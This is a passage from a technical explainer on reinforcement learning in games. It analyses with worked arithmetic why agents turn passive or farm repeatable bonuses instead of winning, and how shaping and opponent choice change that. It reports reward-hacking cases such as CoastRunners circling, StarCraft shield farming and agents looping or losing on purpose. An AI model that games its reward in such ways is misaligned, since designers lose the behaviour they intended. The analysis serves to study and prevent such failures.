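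In another version, agents gained reward by eating each other but lost none when they were eaten, so each bite increased the pair's total reward. Some agents learned to take turns letting the other eat part of them. The best policy earned 8.9, compared with 3.3 under ordinary training, and attacked more than twice as often. Many of these attacks were cooperative, so two opponents may be working together even when they attack each other often.

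Tang and colleagues used reward randomisation to look for the equilibrium that gave the agents the highest reward. In the survival arena, the same rule could favour a pair that avoided fighting. A designer who wants agents to fight would therefore have to judge the candidate pairs by the intended goal, such as winning matches, instead of by the shaped reward.

### Predators that stop hunting

Experiments with simulated predators show the effect of failed coordination more directly. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight predators that shared their rewards. At least two had to act together to capture a prey, and an agent that tried alone was penalized. With no penalty, every method learned to hunt. As the penalty rose to 5, existing methods learned to avoid the capture action,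 and their returns fell to about 0.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, got similar results with a reward of 10 for a joint capture. They tested two standard methods, VDN and QMIX, which combine separate value estimates for each agent into one for the team. Agents trained with QMIX ended up inactive, with a return of 0. Those trained with VDN learned to hunt when the penalty for a failed attempt was 2, but not when it was 4. With a penalty of 2, a predator next to the prey should try to capture it if a partner joins in more than 2/12 (17%) of the time. With a penalty of 4, the threshold rises to 4/14 (29%). Early in training, partners are seldom in the right place and choosing the same action.

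A smaller game shows how exploration can lead agents away from the best joint choice. Two agents each choose one of three actions. They get 8 if both choose the first, −12 if only one does and 0 otherwise. If the partner picks the first action with probability q, that action has an expected reward of 20q − 12, and either of the others has −12q. The first is better only if q is above 3/8. A partner that explores at random picks it 1/3 of the time, so the first action has a lower expected reward than the others. In this game, QMIX estimated the value of the best joint choice at −7.76 instead of 8.

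Zhang and colleagues corrected this by giving each agent a second set of estimates that track the highest returns its actions have led to. When exploring, agents choose actions with high values in this second set more often, so both are more likely to try the first action together. QMIX then estimated the value of that joint action at 7.8, and predators trained this way learned to hunt at both penalties.

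Tao and colleagues changed the estimates instead. Their method first settles on a joint action, then treats every joint action no better than that one as worth 0 and searches again. Predators trained this way hunted well even when the penalty was 5. Both remedies left the game's rewards unchanged. Inaction was an equilibrium because no predator could gain by attempting a capture alone, but the same rewards also allowed a much better equilibrium.

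### One advances and the other yields

Two identical agents that need to avoid a clash don't always both hold back. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents to cross a 64 × 64 grid without colliding. Each agent received a reward for reaching the opposite side, a large penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step.

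The agents started from symmetric positions but learned different roles. One went straight to its goal, while the other stepped aside when their paths ran in opposite directions and waited when they crossed at right angles. The roles depended on chance. The agent that first discovered the reward for arriving learned to take the shortest path, and the other learned to give way.

The arrangement is an equilibrium of the hawk–dove game, a model of animal conflict in which a player's best reply to aggression is to yield. Suppose going straight without a collision is worth 1, avoiding the other agent 0.8 and colliding −1. An agent should go straight only if the other yields more than (0.8 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 90% of the time. If the other always yields, going straight is better, so mutual avoidance can't last. In the survival arena, by contrast, an agent that attacked a peaceful opponent of equal strength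 would have lost its future survival rewards, so both had reason to remain peaceful.

Reddi and Vinnicombe don't report how many training runs ended with this division of roles, so the result shows that it can arise but not how reliably. The agent that steps aside is adapting to a partner that never gives way, since a bolder policy would only lead to collisions.

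## Collecting rewards instead of competing

An agent may also neglect a contest because something else in the game earns it more reward. This can look like the passivity that a penalty for losing causes, since the agent doesn't try to win in either case. Lowering that penalty might get a passive boxing agent to attack, but it wouldn't stop a boat-racing agent from circling to hit targets that earn a bonus.

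### What a repeatable bonus is worth

Suppose an agent can collect a bonus b at every step for as long as it likes. With a discount factor γ, the bonuses are worth

b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ).

A reward of G that the agent reaches after n steps with probability p is worth γ^n × p × G, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.005 per step is worth up to 0.5. A 60% chance of a win worth 1 after 100 steps is worth 0.37 × 0.6 = 0.22. If the agent can't do both, it should collect the bonus, even though each bonus is 1/200 of the reward for winning. This would be true even if the win were certain, and at a 60% chance any bonus above 0.0022 per step is enough.

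Making the agent more patient by raising γ to 0.999 doesn't help. The value of the win rises from 0.22 to 0.54, but the value of the bonuses rises from 0.5 to 5. A time limit helps by capping the number of bonuses, but with γ = 0.99 and 300 steps left, the bonuses are still worth 0.48.

In many games the agent can collect the bonus first and win later. Suppose the agent can win with certainty at any step, which earns a reward G and ends the episode. Waiting one more step earns a bonus b but reduces the discounted value of the win by (1 − γ)G, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the agent should therefore put off winning forever if b is more than 1% of G.

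In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a puzzle in which an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A language model wrote the reward function and included +0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. At their discount factor of 0.99, these bonuses can add up to 2 if the agent rarely has to turn, while the puzzle's own reward for success is at most 1. A reward function written by people also included extra rewards, but agents trained with it solved the same puzzle every time. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can't accumulate a bonus it gets only once, such as one for picking up the key.

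### CoastRunners: targets that come back

The best-known example is the boat-racing agent that OpenAI described in 2016. The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would reflect finishing the race. But the agent got more points by circling in a lagoon than it could have by completing the course normally, and it outscored human players.

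The targets would have been a reasonable way to guide the agent along the course if they had not reappeared after being hit. Suppose a course has 30 targets worth one point each. If each target can be hit only once, an agent can earn at most 30 points and has to travel the whole course to get them. If three of the targets reappear every 50 steps, an agent that stays beside them has 30 points after 500 steps and can keep earning more.

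Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour, suggest that the agent probably wouldn't have circled forever if the track had no lagoon or the targets were in slightly different positions. A designer therefore can't detect the problem from the reward function alone. DeepMind (2020) noted that the bonus changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that looping can't raise a policy's return from potential-based shaping.

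### Opponents as a source of reward

An opponent can be a source of repeatable rewards. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped design a set of battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controlled each unit, and the designers rewarded the agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields. The shields of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regenerate over time, so the agents learned to let these enemies recover and then damage them again, even when they could have killed them.

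The agents in such a battle hold back because doing so can earn more reward, though someone watching could easily mistake this for timidity. If each point of damage is worth 1, killing an enemy with 40 points of health left earns 40 once. Removing 40 points of shield each time it regenerates earns more in total from the second time on, unless the battle is about to end or the kill brings a large bonus.

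A similar thing happened in a 2021 competition based on NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. Agents win so rarely that rewarding only wins gives them almost nothing to learn from, so developers commonly trained them on the game's score. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of descending towards the amulet.

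### Roller Champions: a bonus of 0.003

Iskander and colleagues saw agents pursue a much smaller bonus instead of goals in Roller Champions, the skating game in which they also varied the penalty for the other team's goals. To encourage the agents to skate on the arena's walls, they gave the ball carrier a bonus that rose with its height on the wall, to a maximum of 0.003, but only while its skates were on the surface. A goal was worth 2 per point scored. The agents increased their total reward, but they quickly unlearned scoring and stopped playing the game. A reward for passing the ball to teammates had the same result.

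Iskander and colleagues say the agents preferred the wall bonus because it was more immediate. The arithmetic above suggests that it may also have been worth more, depending on the discount factor and how often the agents received the bonus, neither of which they report. The agents made a decision every 15 updates of the game's physics. If a carrier at the top of the wall received the bonus at every update, it earned 0.045 per decision. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, that is worth up to 4.5, more than twice as much as a one-point goal. Since a goal ended the training episode, an agent that put off even a certain one-point goal would gain 0.045 per decision and lose only 0.02.

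If the carrier received the bonus only once per decision, the bonus was worth at most 0.3, and a team with an open goal should have scored. In that case, the agents probably made a mistake in learning. The wall bonus arrives almost at once, while a goal comes only after a long series of checkpoints, so the agent can much more easily learn which action earned the bonus. But failure to discover scoring can't be the explanation, because the agents had learned to score and later unlearned it.

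The developers' final system rewarded only checkpoints and goals. Agents trained on it consistently learned wall skating, which they used to avoid opponents, and coordinated passing. A player who had carried the ball past the first two checkpoints would often pass it to a teammate waiting at the third. These skills did not need their own rewards because they helped the team score, but the coordinated play took about 30 million training steps to appear.

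### When a combat unit is worth more than a win

Some reward functions make winning a minor source of reward. In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained agents to play μRTS, a simplified strategy game in which players harvest resources, construct buildings and attack each other. One agent received more reward for producing a single combat unit (+7) than for winning the game (+5). It also received +1 each time it harvested a resource, returned a resource to base, produced a worker or made a valid attack.

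In the game shown as typical, this agent built an army and attacked enemy units, but it still hadn't won after 6,000 steps. Another agent learned only from match results, although early in training it mostly followed the moves of an agent with the larger set of rewards. The agent that learned from match results was about to win at step 440.

A reward function with this weakness doesn't always lead to reward collecting. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) used +10 for a win and +4 for each combat unit, so three units were worth more than a win. They acknowledged that agents could earn more in other ways than by winning, but their best agent could defeat every competition program they tested it against.

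The opponents may explain the difference. The 2020 agent faced a program that chose its moves largely at random, so the agent could delay winning at little risk. The later agents trained against strong programs, including the winner of the 2020 μRTS competition, and these programs would probably have destroyed an agent that only built units. Huang and colleagues also selected training runs for evaluation by match results rather than by the full reward, which would tend to exclude agents that collected rewards without winning.

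### When staying alive is the bonus

A reward for each step survived can cause both reward collecting and passivity. The agent collects the reward by staying alive and loses all future survival rewards if it dies, so the reward also acts as an extra penalty for dying. With γ = 0.99, an agent that gets 0.01 per step alive loses up to 1 in discounted future reward when it dies, on top of any penalty the designer has set. The agents in the survival arena faced this kind of reward. Mohan's tennis agent gets a similar reward of 0.05 for continuing a rally, except that a rally also ends when the agent wins the point.

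Survival rewards can be useful early in training. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for keeping a simulated walker from falling, then tested all the walkers without the bonus. The walker trained with a bonus of 1 did best by far. Without a bonus, even a basic walk was too difficult to learn. With a bonus of 5, the agent exploited the reward for staying upright and neglected the other rewards.

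Even when survival is the only goal, a bonus for cautious behaviour may not help. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared rewards for simulated aircraft whose task was to escape. Aircraft trained only with penalties survived longest, and adding a reward at each step for keeping their distance gave slightly worse results. The paper's explanation is that these rewards could add up to more than the penalty for being destroyed. But a destroyed aircraft also loses its later rewards, so the bonus should have made survival more valuable. In recordings, aircraft that also had to fly fast to earn the bonus left the permitted area more often, which may explain some of the losses.

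### Lingering and ending early

If an agent gets the same reward c at every step, an episode of T steps has a return of c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). This return rises with T when c is positive, so the agent should prolong the episode, and falls with T when c is negative, so the agent should end it as soon as possible. *DERAIL* (2020) turns this into a simple test for learning algorithms. An agent can move back and forth between two states or enter a third, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version of the test and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards long episodes does well in the first version and badly in the second.

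In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied this effect in imitation learning, where a second network rewards the agent for behaving like an expert. In their example, the expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal. The two moves earn about 0.30 and 0.48, while going back from the second state to the first earns almost nothing. With rewards discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, copying the expert exactly is worth 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.48 ≈ 0.77. Going back once before continuing to the goal is worth about 1.06, because the agent gets the first reward twice. If the rewards stayed the same, going back and forth forever would be worth about 15.

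Negative rewards at every step prevent this looping but can lead agents to end episodes early without completing the task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested positive and negative rewards on small navigation tasks. With positive rewards, agents failed to learn and every episode ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode early. When episodes could also end early in other ways, agents trained on negative rewards finished sooner but succeeded less often than agents trained on rewards that could be positive or negative.

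In a match, losing is such an alternative ending. Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, each step carries a penalty of 0.01, and 200 steps remain. Without discounting, playing on until time runs out gives a return of −2, while losing at once gives only −1. An agent that can't win soon should therefore lose on purpose. A designer who adds a step penalty to make an agent attack may get reckless attacks that look like attempts to win but mainly serve to end the match.

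Subtracting a constant from positive step rewards can remove the incentive to linger, but the right constant may be hard to find. *ProRL* (2026) reports that positive step rewards led a recommendation system to produce sequences of the maximum length, about ten items. Fixed corrections worked only within a very narrow range.

### A squad that retreated from a retreating opponent

*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (Nair and Karim, 2026) describes a combat game in which five agents fight one scripted opponent. Each agent received up to 0.01 per step for being close to the opponent, 0.001 per step for staying alive, 0.5 for each hit and 5 for being alive when the squad won. It lost 1 for dying and 2 if the whole squad died.

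In one version, the squad also received a tactic in each training episode and earned a bonus for following it. The bonus for retreating grew with distance and could fully cancel the bonus for being close. When the opponent was also scripted to retreat, both sides moved apart and the agents collected rewards without fighting. Training collapsed after about 1.6 million steps.

A rough calculation shows why attacking might not have been worthwhile. If the two distance bonuses always added up to 0.01, an agent earned 0.011 per step anywhere in the arena. With Nair and Karim's discount factor of 0.99, these rewards total at most 1.1. Leaving out the reward for hits, even a certain win is worth less than that if it is more than about 150 steps away. The opponent was also faster than the agents, so they could not easily catch it.

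Nair and Karim halved several of the bonuses, including the one for retreating, and stopped assigning the retreat tactic against opponents that might also retreat. Training then finished without another collapse. Since they made both changes at once, the result doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough.

The version without assigned tactics trained smoothly and ended with an average reward of about 56 per episode, of which winning could contribute at most 5. In later tests against its last training opponent, the squad won 11% of its matches, and 60% ran out of time. The squad may have been too weak to win more often, so a high reward with few wins doesn't prove that an agent is collecting rewards instead of trying to win. Wang and colleagues used high reward with low success as an automatic warning sign in their puzzles, and it sometimes led them to change reward functions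 that were working. On one puzzle, the average success rate over three runs was 71% with the warning and 100% without it.

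## Changing the reward to restore attack

A designer whose agent won't attack usually starts by changing the reward. Some added rewards guide learning without changing which policy is best, and these may be enough for an agent that has never found a good attack. But if cautious play earns the most reward, the designer has to change what the agent gets for winning, losing or waiting.

### Potential-based shaping

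Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced the standard way to guide an agent without changing its goal. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher in more promising states. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For example, suppose a fighter's potential is 0 when it is far from its opponent and 0.5 when it is close. With γ = 0.9, moving close adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the reward, and moving away at the next step subtracts 0.5. Discounted by one step, that penalty is 0.45, so the round trip adds nothing. If the fighter instead received a plain bonus of 0.45 for each approach and no penalty for retreating, it could keep gaining reward by stepping in and out for the whole match.

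*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes how Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point.

With potential-based shaping, the extra rewards cancel over a whole episode. If the episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, their discounted sum is

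[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))].

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contains −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to every potential between the first state and the last, which leaves γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the last state has a potential of 0, the sum is −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence its starting state, so the return of every policy changes by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

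Klassen notes that the ideal potential of a state is the return an optimal agent would expect from that state. The best action is then the one with the highest expected immediate reward, so the agent no longer has to learn about distant consequences. A designer rarely knows these values, but a rough estimate can still speed up learning.

### The potential at the end of a match

The proof holds only if the last state has a potential of 0. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that ignoring this condition can change the best policy. In one example, an agent chooses between an ending worth 100 and an ending worth nothing. If the designer gives them potentials of 10 and 1,000 respectively, the shaped reward favors the worthless ending at any discount factor above about 0.1. The condition also applies when a time limit cuts the episode short.

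This mistake can make a fighter passive. Suppose a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, there is no discounting, and the potential is the fraction of health the fighter has left. The fighter starts at full health, so shaping adds the final potential minus 1 to each result. If the designer leaves the final potential in place, a win with half its health left is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, a loss is worth −1 − 1 = −2, and a timeout at full health is worth 0. The engagement threshold is then 2/2.5 = 80% instead of 50%. Setting the final potential to 0 makes the win worth 0, the loss −2 and the timeout −1, which restores the 50% threshold.

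### Shaping with several learning agents

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the proof to games. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes all of an agent's returns by the same amount, so its best replies don't change. The equilibria depend only on these best replies, so they don't change either.

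Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved this independently and allowed each agent its own potential. They also showed that no other form of shaping has this guarantee for every game. For deterministic environments, *ARMS* (2026), a method for shaping rewards automatically, instead requires the new reward to rank each agent's possible histories in the same order as the old one. Keeping the same ranking isn't enough in fights with random outcomes. A draw ranks between a win and a loss whether the reward for losing is −1 or −5, but the engagement threshold is 1/2 in the first case and 5/6 in the second.

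Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where one agent first decides whether the pair plays safe, for a reward of 9, or takes a risk. If it takes the risk, each agent picks one of two actions, and they get 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. The risk is worthwhile only if they match more than 95% of the time.

Without shaping, the agents learned to take the risk and match in 72% of cases. A potential that was higher for taking the risk and matching raised this to 100%. A misleading potential, highest when the agents failed to match, lowered it to 0%. The misled agents settled on the safe option and never on mismatching, because mismatching isn't an equilibrium. They settled after about 10,000 episodes, while the unshaped agents took 29,000, so a potential that speeds up learning isn't necessarily a good one.

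Devlin and Kudenko then tried rewards that were not potential-based, including 10 for taking the risk and 30 for mismatching. Mismatching now earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, compared with 20 for matching and 9 for playing safe, and the agents learned to mismatch.

Shaping affects the outcome because it changes what the agents try early on. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, shaping has the same effect as adding each state's potential to the agent's initial value estimates. An agent learning alone can eventually correct a bad initial estimate if it keeps exploring. When several agents learn together, the others may adapt to one agent's early mistakes, and they can all settle into an equilibrium that none of them has a reason to leave.

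### What guidance can't do

Potential-based shaping can help an agent discover attack, but it can't make attack the best choice under a reward that favours caution. If a win is worth +1, a loss −5 and a draw 0, an agent that wins 60% of its fights should decline them, whatever potential the designer adds.

Such shaping also doesn't favour one action over another when both lead to the same next state. At the last step of the two-action duel, attacking and waiting both end the match, so both receive the same extra reward, −Φ(s). The shaping therefore doesn't help an agent that has wrongly given up attacking.

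Shaping helps more when a fight has several stages. If the potential is the agent's lead in health, the agent gets a reward as soon as it lands a hit instead of at the end of the match. But it also gets a penalty as soon as it takes a hit, so an unskilled agent may learn sooner to avoid fights.

### Changes that make fighting worthwhile

To change the best policy, a designer has to change how fighting compares with waiting in expected reward. With rewards of w = 1 for a win, l = −5 for a loss and d = 0 for waiting, the engagement threshold is 83%. The table shows how five changes affect this threshold when the agent has one chance to fight, with 50 steps left, and rewards are not discounted.

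| Change | Effect on the comparison | New threshold | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| A draw costs 1 | Lowers d by 1 | 67% | The agent gives up a defence that would have saved a draw |
| Every step costs 0.02 | Lowers d by 1 | 67% | The agent loses on purpose to end the match |
| Every step away from the opponent costs 0.02 | Lowers d by 1 if waiting means staying away | 67% | The agent stays close but doesn't attack |
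| An attack earns a bonus of 1 | Raises the value of fighting by 1 | 67% | The agent repeats harmless attacks |
| A loss costs 4 instead of 5 | Raises l by 1 | 80% | With larger cuts, the agent starts fights it will probably lose |

Cutting the loss penalty by 1 has the smallest effect because the penalty applies only when the agent loses, which happens in one fight in five at the new threshold. The penalty has to fall to 2 to lower the threshold to 67%.

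Reducing the penalty for losing doesn't change the best policy if the agent can't play for a draw or delay a loss. It may also fail to restore attack because the penalty wasn't causing the caution. Mohan's tennis agent blocked an even larger share of returns after the penalty for losing a point fell from 5 to 1.

Making draws as bad as losses, as Bansal and colleagues did in their sumo matches, removes any reason to wait for a draw. This makes sense in a contest meant to produce a winner. But if neither agent can win yet, both receive the same penalty in every match, so they can't learn from the result which actions were better.

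A per-step penalty can make losing early better than playing to a draw if the penalty for losing is too small. With a penalty of 0.02 per step and a loss worth −5, losing at once is better only if more than 250 steps remain. If the designer also reduces the loss penalty to 1, this threshold falls to 50 steps, so two changes that work separately can together encourage the agent to lose early. The per-step penalty must also apply whether or not the agent acts. In MiniHedgemony, a penalty for unnecessary or expensive actions made the agents passive.

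A bonus for every attack is easy to exploit, because an agent can attack empty space. A bonus only for hits is better, but agents can exploit it too, as the StarCraft agents that let enemy shields regenerate did. An extra reward for winning by attacking is harder to exploit, because the agent has to win to receive it. In the example above, an extra 1 for winning the fight lowers the threshold to 5/7, or 71%.

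A distance penalty rewards the agent for being close to the opponent, whether or not it attacks. An agent that stands next to its opponent without attacking avoids the whole penalty, so its threshold returns to 83%. The penalty can also push a fighter with good long-range attacks into a worse position. If the designer only wants to help a beginner find its opponent, a potential based on distance is safer, because the agent loses the extra reward when it retreats.

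When two learning agents have settled into a truce, the designer can remove their joint gain by subtracting the opponent's reward from each agent's own. With +1 for a win and −5 for a loss, the winner then gets 1 + 5 = 6 and the loser gets −6, so the win probability above which attacking is worthwhile falls to 50%. In the survival arena, the rewards of two living agents would cancel, so neither would gain by prolonging the match.

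*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example of a reward change that produces cooperation instead of conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If each player receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. Designers who want agents to fight should therefore be careful about sharing rewards between opponents.

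Making a game zero-sum doesn't always produce bolder play, however. In Roller Champions, the zero-sum setting gave the most cautious agents.

Some designers use rewards to make agents cautious on purpose. The 2025 fighting-game study *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System* included agents with defensive and cowardly styles to give human players more varied opponents. Its defensive agent kept a greater distance, which shows that a reward can change how an agent fights. Such an agent may win less often and still do what its designer wanted. The Blade & Soul developers also used different reward weights to create distinct styles.

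### Fading out the extra rewards

A reward that gets a beginner to attack may be wrong for a skilled agent. In the Pommerman example with a harmless opponent, a beginner has only a 1.7% chance of surviving the eight bombs it needs. Bombing would be worthwhile at those odds only if the penalty for dying fell from 1 to about 0.017. A skilled agent trained with such a small penalty would have almost no reason to prefer a draw to dying.

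Designers can get around this by changing the reward during training. Bansal and colleagues rewarded their agents with

r = αe + (1 − α)R,

where e is the dense reward for basic skills, R is the reward for the result, and α falls steadily to 0. Once α reaches 0, only the result counts, so the dense reward no longer affects which policy is best. As their sumo matches showed, this can work better than keeping the dense reward throughout.

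The dense reward can still leave bad habits behind. Suppose e is 0.01 for each step survived, a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and one chance to fight comes with 50 steps left. Waiting is worth 0.5α and fighting is worth (1 − α)(2p − 1), so the agent should fight only if

p > 1/2 + α/(4(1 − α)).

While α is above 2/3, no fight is worth starting. At α = 0.5, an agent should fight only if its chance of winning is above 75%, and an agent with a 60% chance should start to fight only once α falls below about 0.29. By then, two agents in self-play may have practiced waiting a lot and attacking very little, so they may not discover that attacking has become worthwhile, even though the final reward is correct.

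Huynh and colleagues faced a related conflict in Pommerman. Their agents needed a reward for exploring to get through the walls, but it distracted them from fighting once they could reach their opponents. The researchers therefore made α fall as the agent killed more opponents, using α = 1 − tanh(1.2x), where x is the average number of opponents killed per game. α is 1 when the agent kills nobody, 0.17 when it kills one opponent per game and 0.02 when it kills both.

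When the agent moved on to harder opponents, its kills dropped and the exploration reward automatically increased again. An agent trained with a steadily falling α also beat the stationary opponents after about 5 million steps. But its performance dropped as soon as it faced moving ones, and it never reached the 55% win rate needed for the next stage. Huynh and colleagues admit that a better-tuned schedule might have worked, so the comparison shows the advantage of not having to guess the schedule in advance, not that steady fading fails in general.

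A designer can also fade or revise a potential-based reward without changing the best policy, as Devlin and Kudenko showed in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012). At each step, the shaping reward is γ times the new state's current potential, minus the potential recorded earlier for the old state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns that this guarantee doesn't cover how quickly or smoothly the agent learns. A neural network that estimates values has to keep adjusting as the potential changes, which can make learning less stable.

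### Generals.io: from shaping to win/loss reward alone

The strategy game Generals.io is the main recent test of whether a strong agent needs reward shaping. Players expand their territory on a grid, build armies and try to capture the opponent's base, but see only the cells near their own territory. Attacking too early can waste an army, but waiting too long may let the opponent build a larger one.

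In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) first trained an agent to imitate moves from 16,320 human games, each with at least one highly rated player, and then improved it by self-play. With only the win/loss reward, the agent soon spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, and experienced players could fend off these attacks.

Straka and Schmid added a potential based on the agent's lead in land, army size and castles (cells that produce extra units). The shaped agent concentrated on building an advantage and avoided unnecessary risks. It won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped agent.

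In this case, shaping made the agent less aggressive. When applied correctly, shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged, so the improvement would have come from better learning rather than a new goal. The measured improvement also depended on the test opponent. Against the original imitation agent, the unshaped agent won 68.8% of games and the shaped one 73.6%, so testing only against that opponent would have shown little of the difference.

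The 2026 agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* learned without reward shaping or human games. It trained for seven days on four GPUs, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a game that reached 2,048 turns. It then beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also won 22 of 23 games against the 2025 agent, which was trained with shaping, and lost the other because of a connection failure.

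The new agent needed help finding its first wins, because the bases in the full game are at least 17 steps apart and an untrained agent rarely captures the other base by chance. Training began with the bases 2–6 steps apart and moved them to 17–28 steps apart over five stages. The agent advanced to the next stage when it won at least 60% of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random. This curriculum gave the agent early experience of successful attacks without changing the reward for winning.

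The developers also compared shaping with the plain win/loss reward in a smaller experiment with four pairs of training runs. The potential depended on the agent's lead in army size and land, and it was 0 at the end of the game, as the proof requires. The shaped agents were weaker on average for about the first 1,500 rounds of training. They then became stronger than the agents trained on the win/loss reward, and after 24 hours they won 75% of games against them.

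By 48 hours the shaped agents' average lead had shrunk from 150 to 90 Elo points. Two of the four pairs were level, but in the other two the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 points. The final agent trained on roughly ten times as much experience as these runs, and its developers expect the advantage of shaping to shrink further with more training. The experiment measured playing strength rather than style, so it doesn't show whether the unshaped agents were too aggressive during training.

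Together, the two projects suggest that shaping is most useful when training time is limited. They don't show that more training would make every passive agent attack. In Generals.io, the win/loss reward already favoured good attacks, and the curriculum helped the agent find them. If a reward favours caution, more training would probably just make the agent better at being cautious.

### Making a draw seem closer in Stratego

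A designer can sometimes get a trained agent to attack more without changing its reward or training it again. The agent in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, called DeepNash, played under a rule that declared a draw after 200 moves in a row without an attack. One of the network's inputs, r, was the fraction of those 200 moves already used. In 2022, when the researchers evaluated the agent, they replaced r with

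r′ = 1 − (1 − r)².

They called this adjustment eagerness. After 50 moves without an attack, r is 0.25 but r′ is about 0.44, as if 88 moves had passed. After 100 moves, r′ is 0.75, as if 150 had passed. The two values are equal only at the start of the count and when the game is drawn.

The researchers wanted to avoid needless draws and the repetitive moves that annoyed human players. An agent that is ahead has good reason to attack before the game ends in a draw, so making the deadline appear earlier should make it act sooner. The same change might encourage an agent that is behind to wait longer, since a draw is better than a loss.

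Eagerness can work only if the agent has learned to respond to an approaching draw. If a policy waits no matter how close the draw is, changing this input won't make it attack.

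## Changing the opponents

The other usual remedy is to change the agent's training opponents while keeping the reward the same. The return from waiting depends on what the opponent does in the meantime, so the same reward can favour caution against one opponent and attack against another.

### A payoff table with three opponents

Suppose an agent can attack or wait, and may meet three kinds of opponent. A blunderer often loses through its own mistakes if the agent waits. A builder grows stronger for as long as the agent waits. A counter-attacker is most dangerous when the agent attacks. Every match ends in a win (+1) or a loss (−1), and the table gives the agent's average reward.

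| Policy | Blunderer | Builder | Counter-attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Wait | +0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |

Waiting earns 0.4 more than attacking against the blunderer and the counter-attacker, but 0.8 less against the builder. If builders make up a share u of the opponents, attacking earns an average of 0.8u − 0.4(1 − u) = 1.2u − 0.4 more than waiting, so attacking is better when u is above 1/3. An agent that trains only against blunderers should wait, however long it trains.

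An agent that can tell its opponents apart does even better. If all three are equally common, always attacking and always waiting both average 0.07, while attacking only the builder averages 0.33. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent to adapt in this way. The agent's training opponents include deliberately flawed players, and its network receives as input the history of earlier hands against the same opponent.

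A drone experiment shows how much an agent can gain from an opponent's mistakes. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) simulated three net-carrying pursuers that had ten seconds to catch one evader. Pursuers that followed a hand-written guidance rule caught the best evader in only 2.9% of episodes, and a pursuer crashed in about 70%. Pursuers trained by self-play caught the same evader in 88% of episodes and crashed in about 8%.

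Gavin and Bronz gave neither side a reward when the other crashed, because they wanted the drones to learn pursuit and evasion instead of ways to make each other crash. An evader isn't passive when it keeps away, since that is its task, but a fighter that keeps away from a clumsy opponent also benefits from the opponent's mistakes. The Pommerman agents did this when they hid until their opponents blew themselves up.

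### A drone that slowed down after its rival crashed

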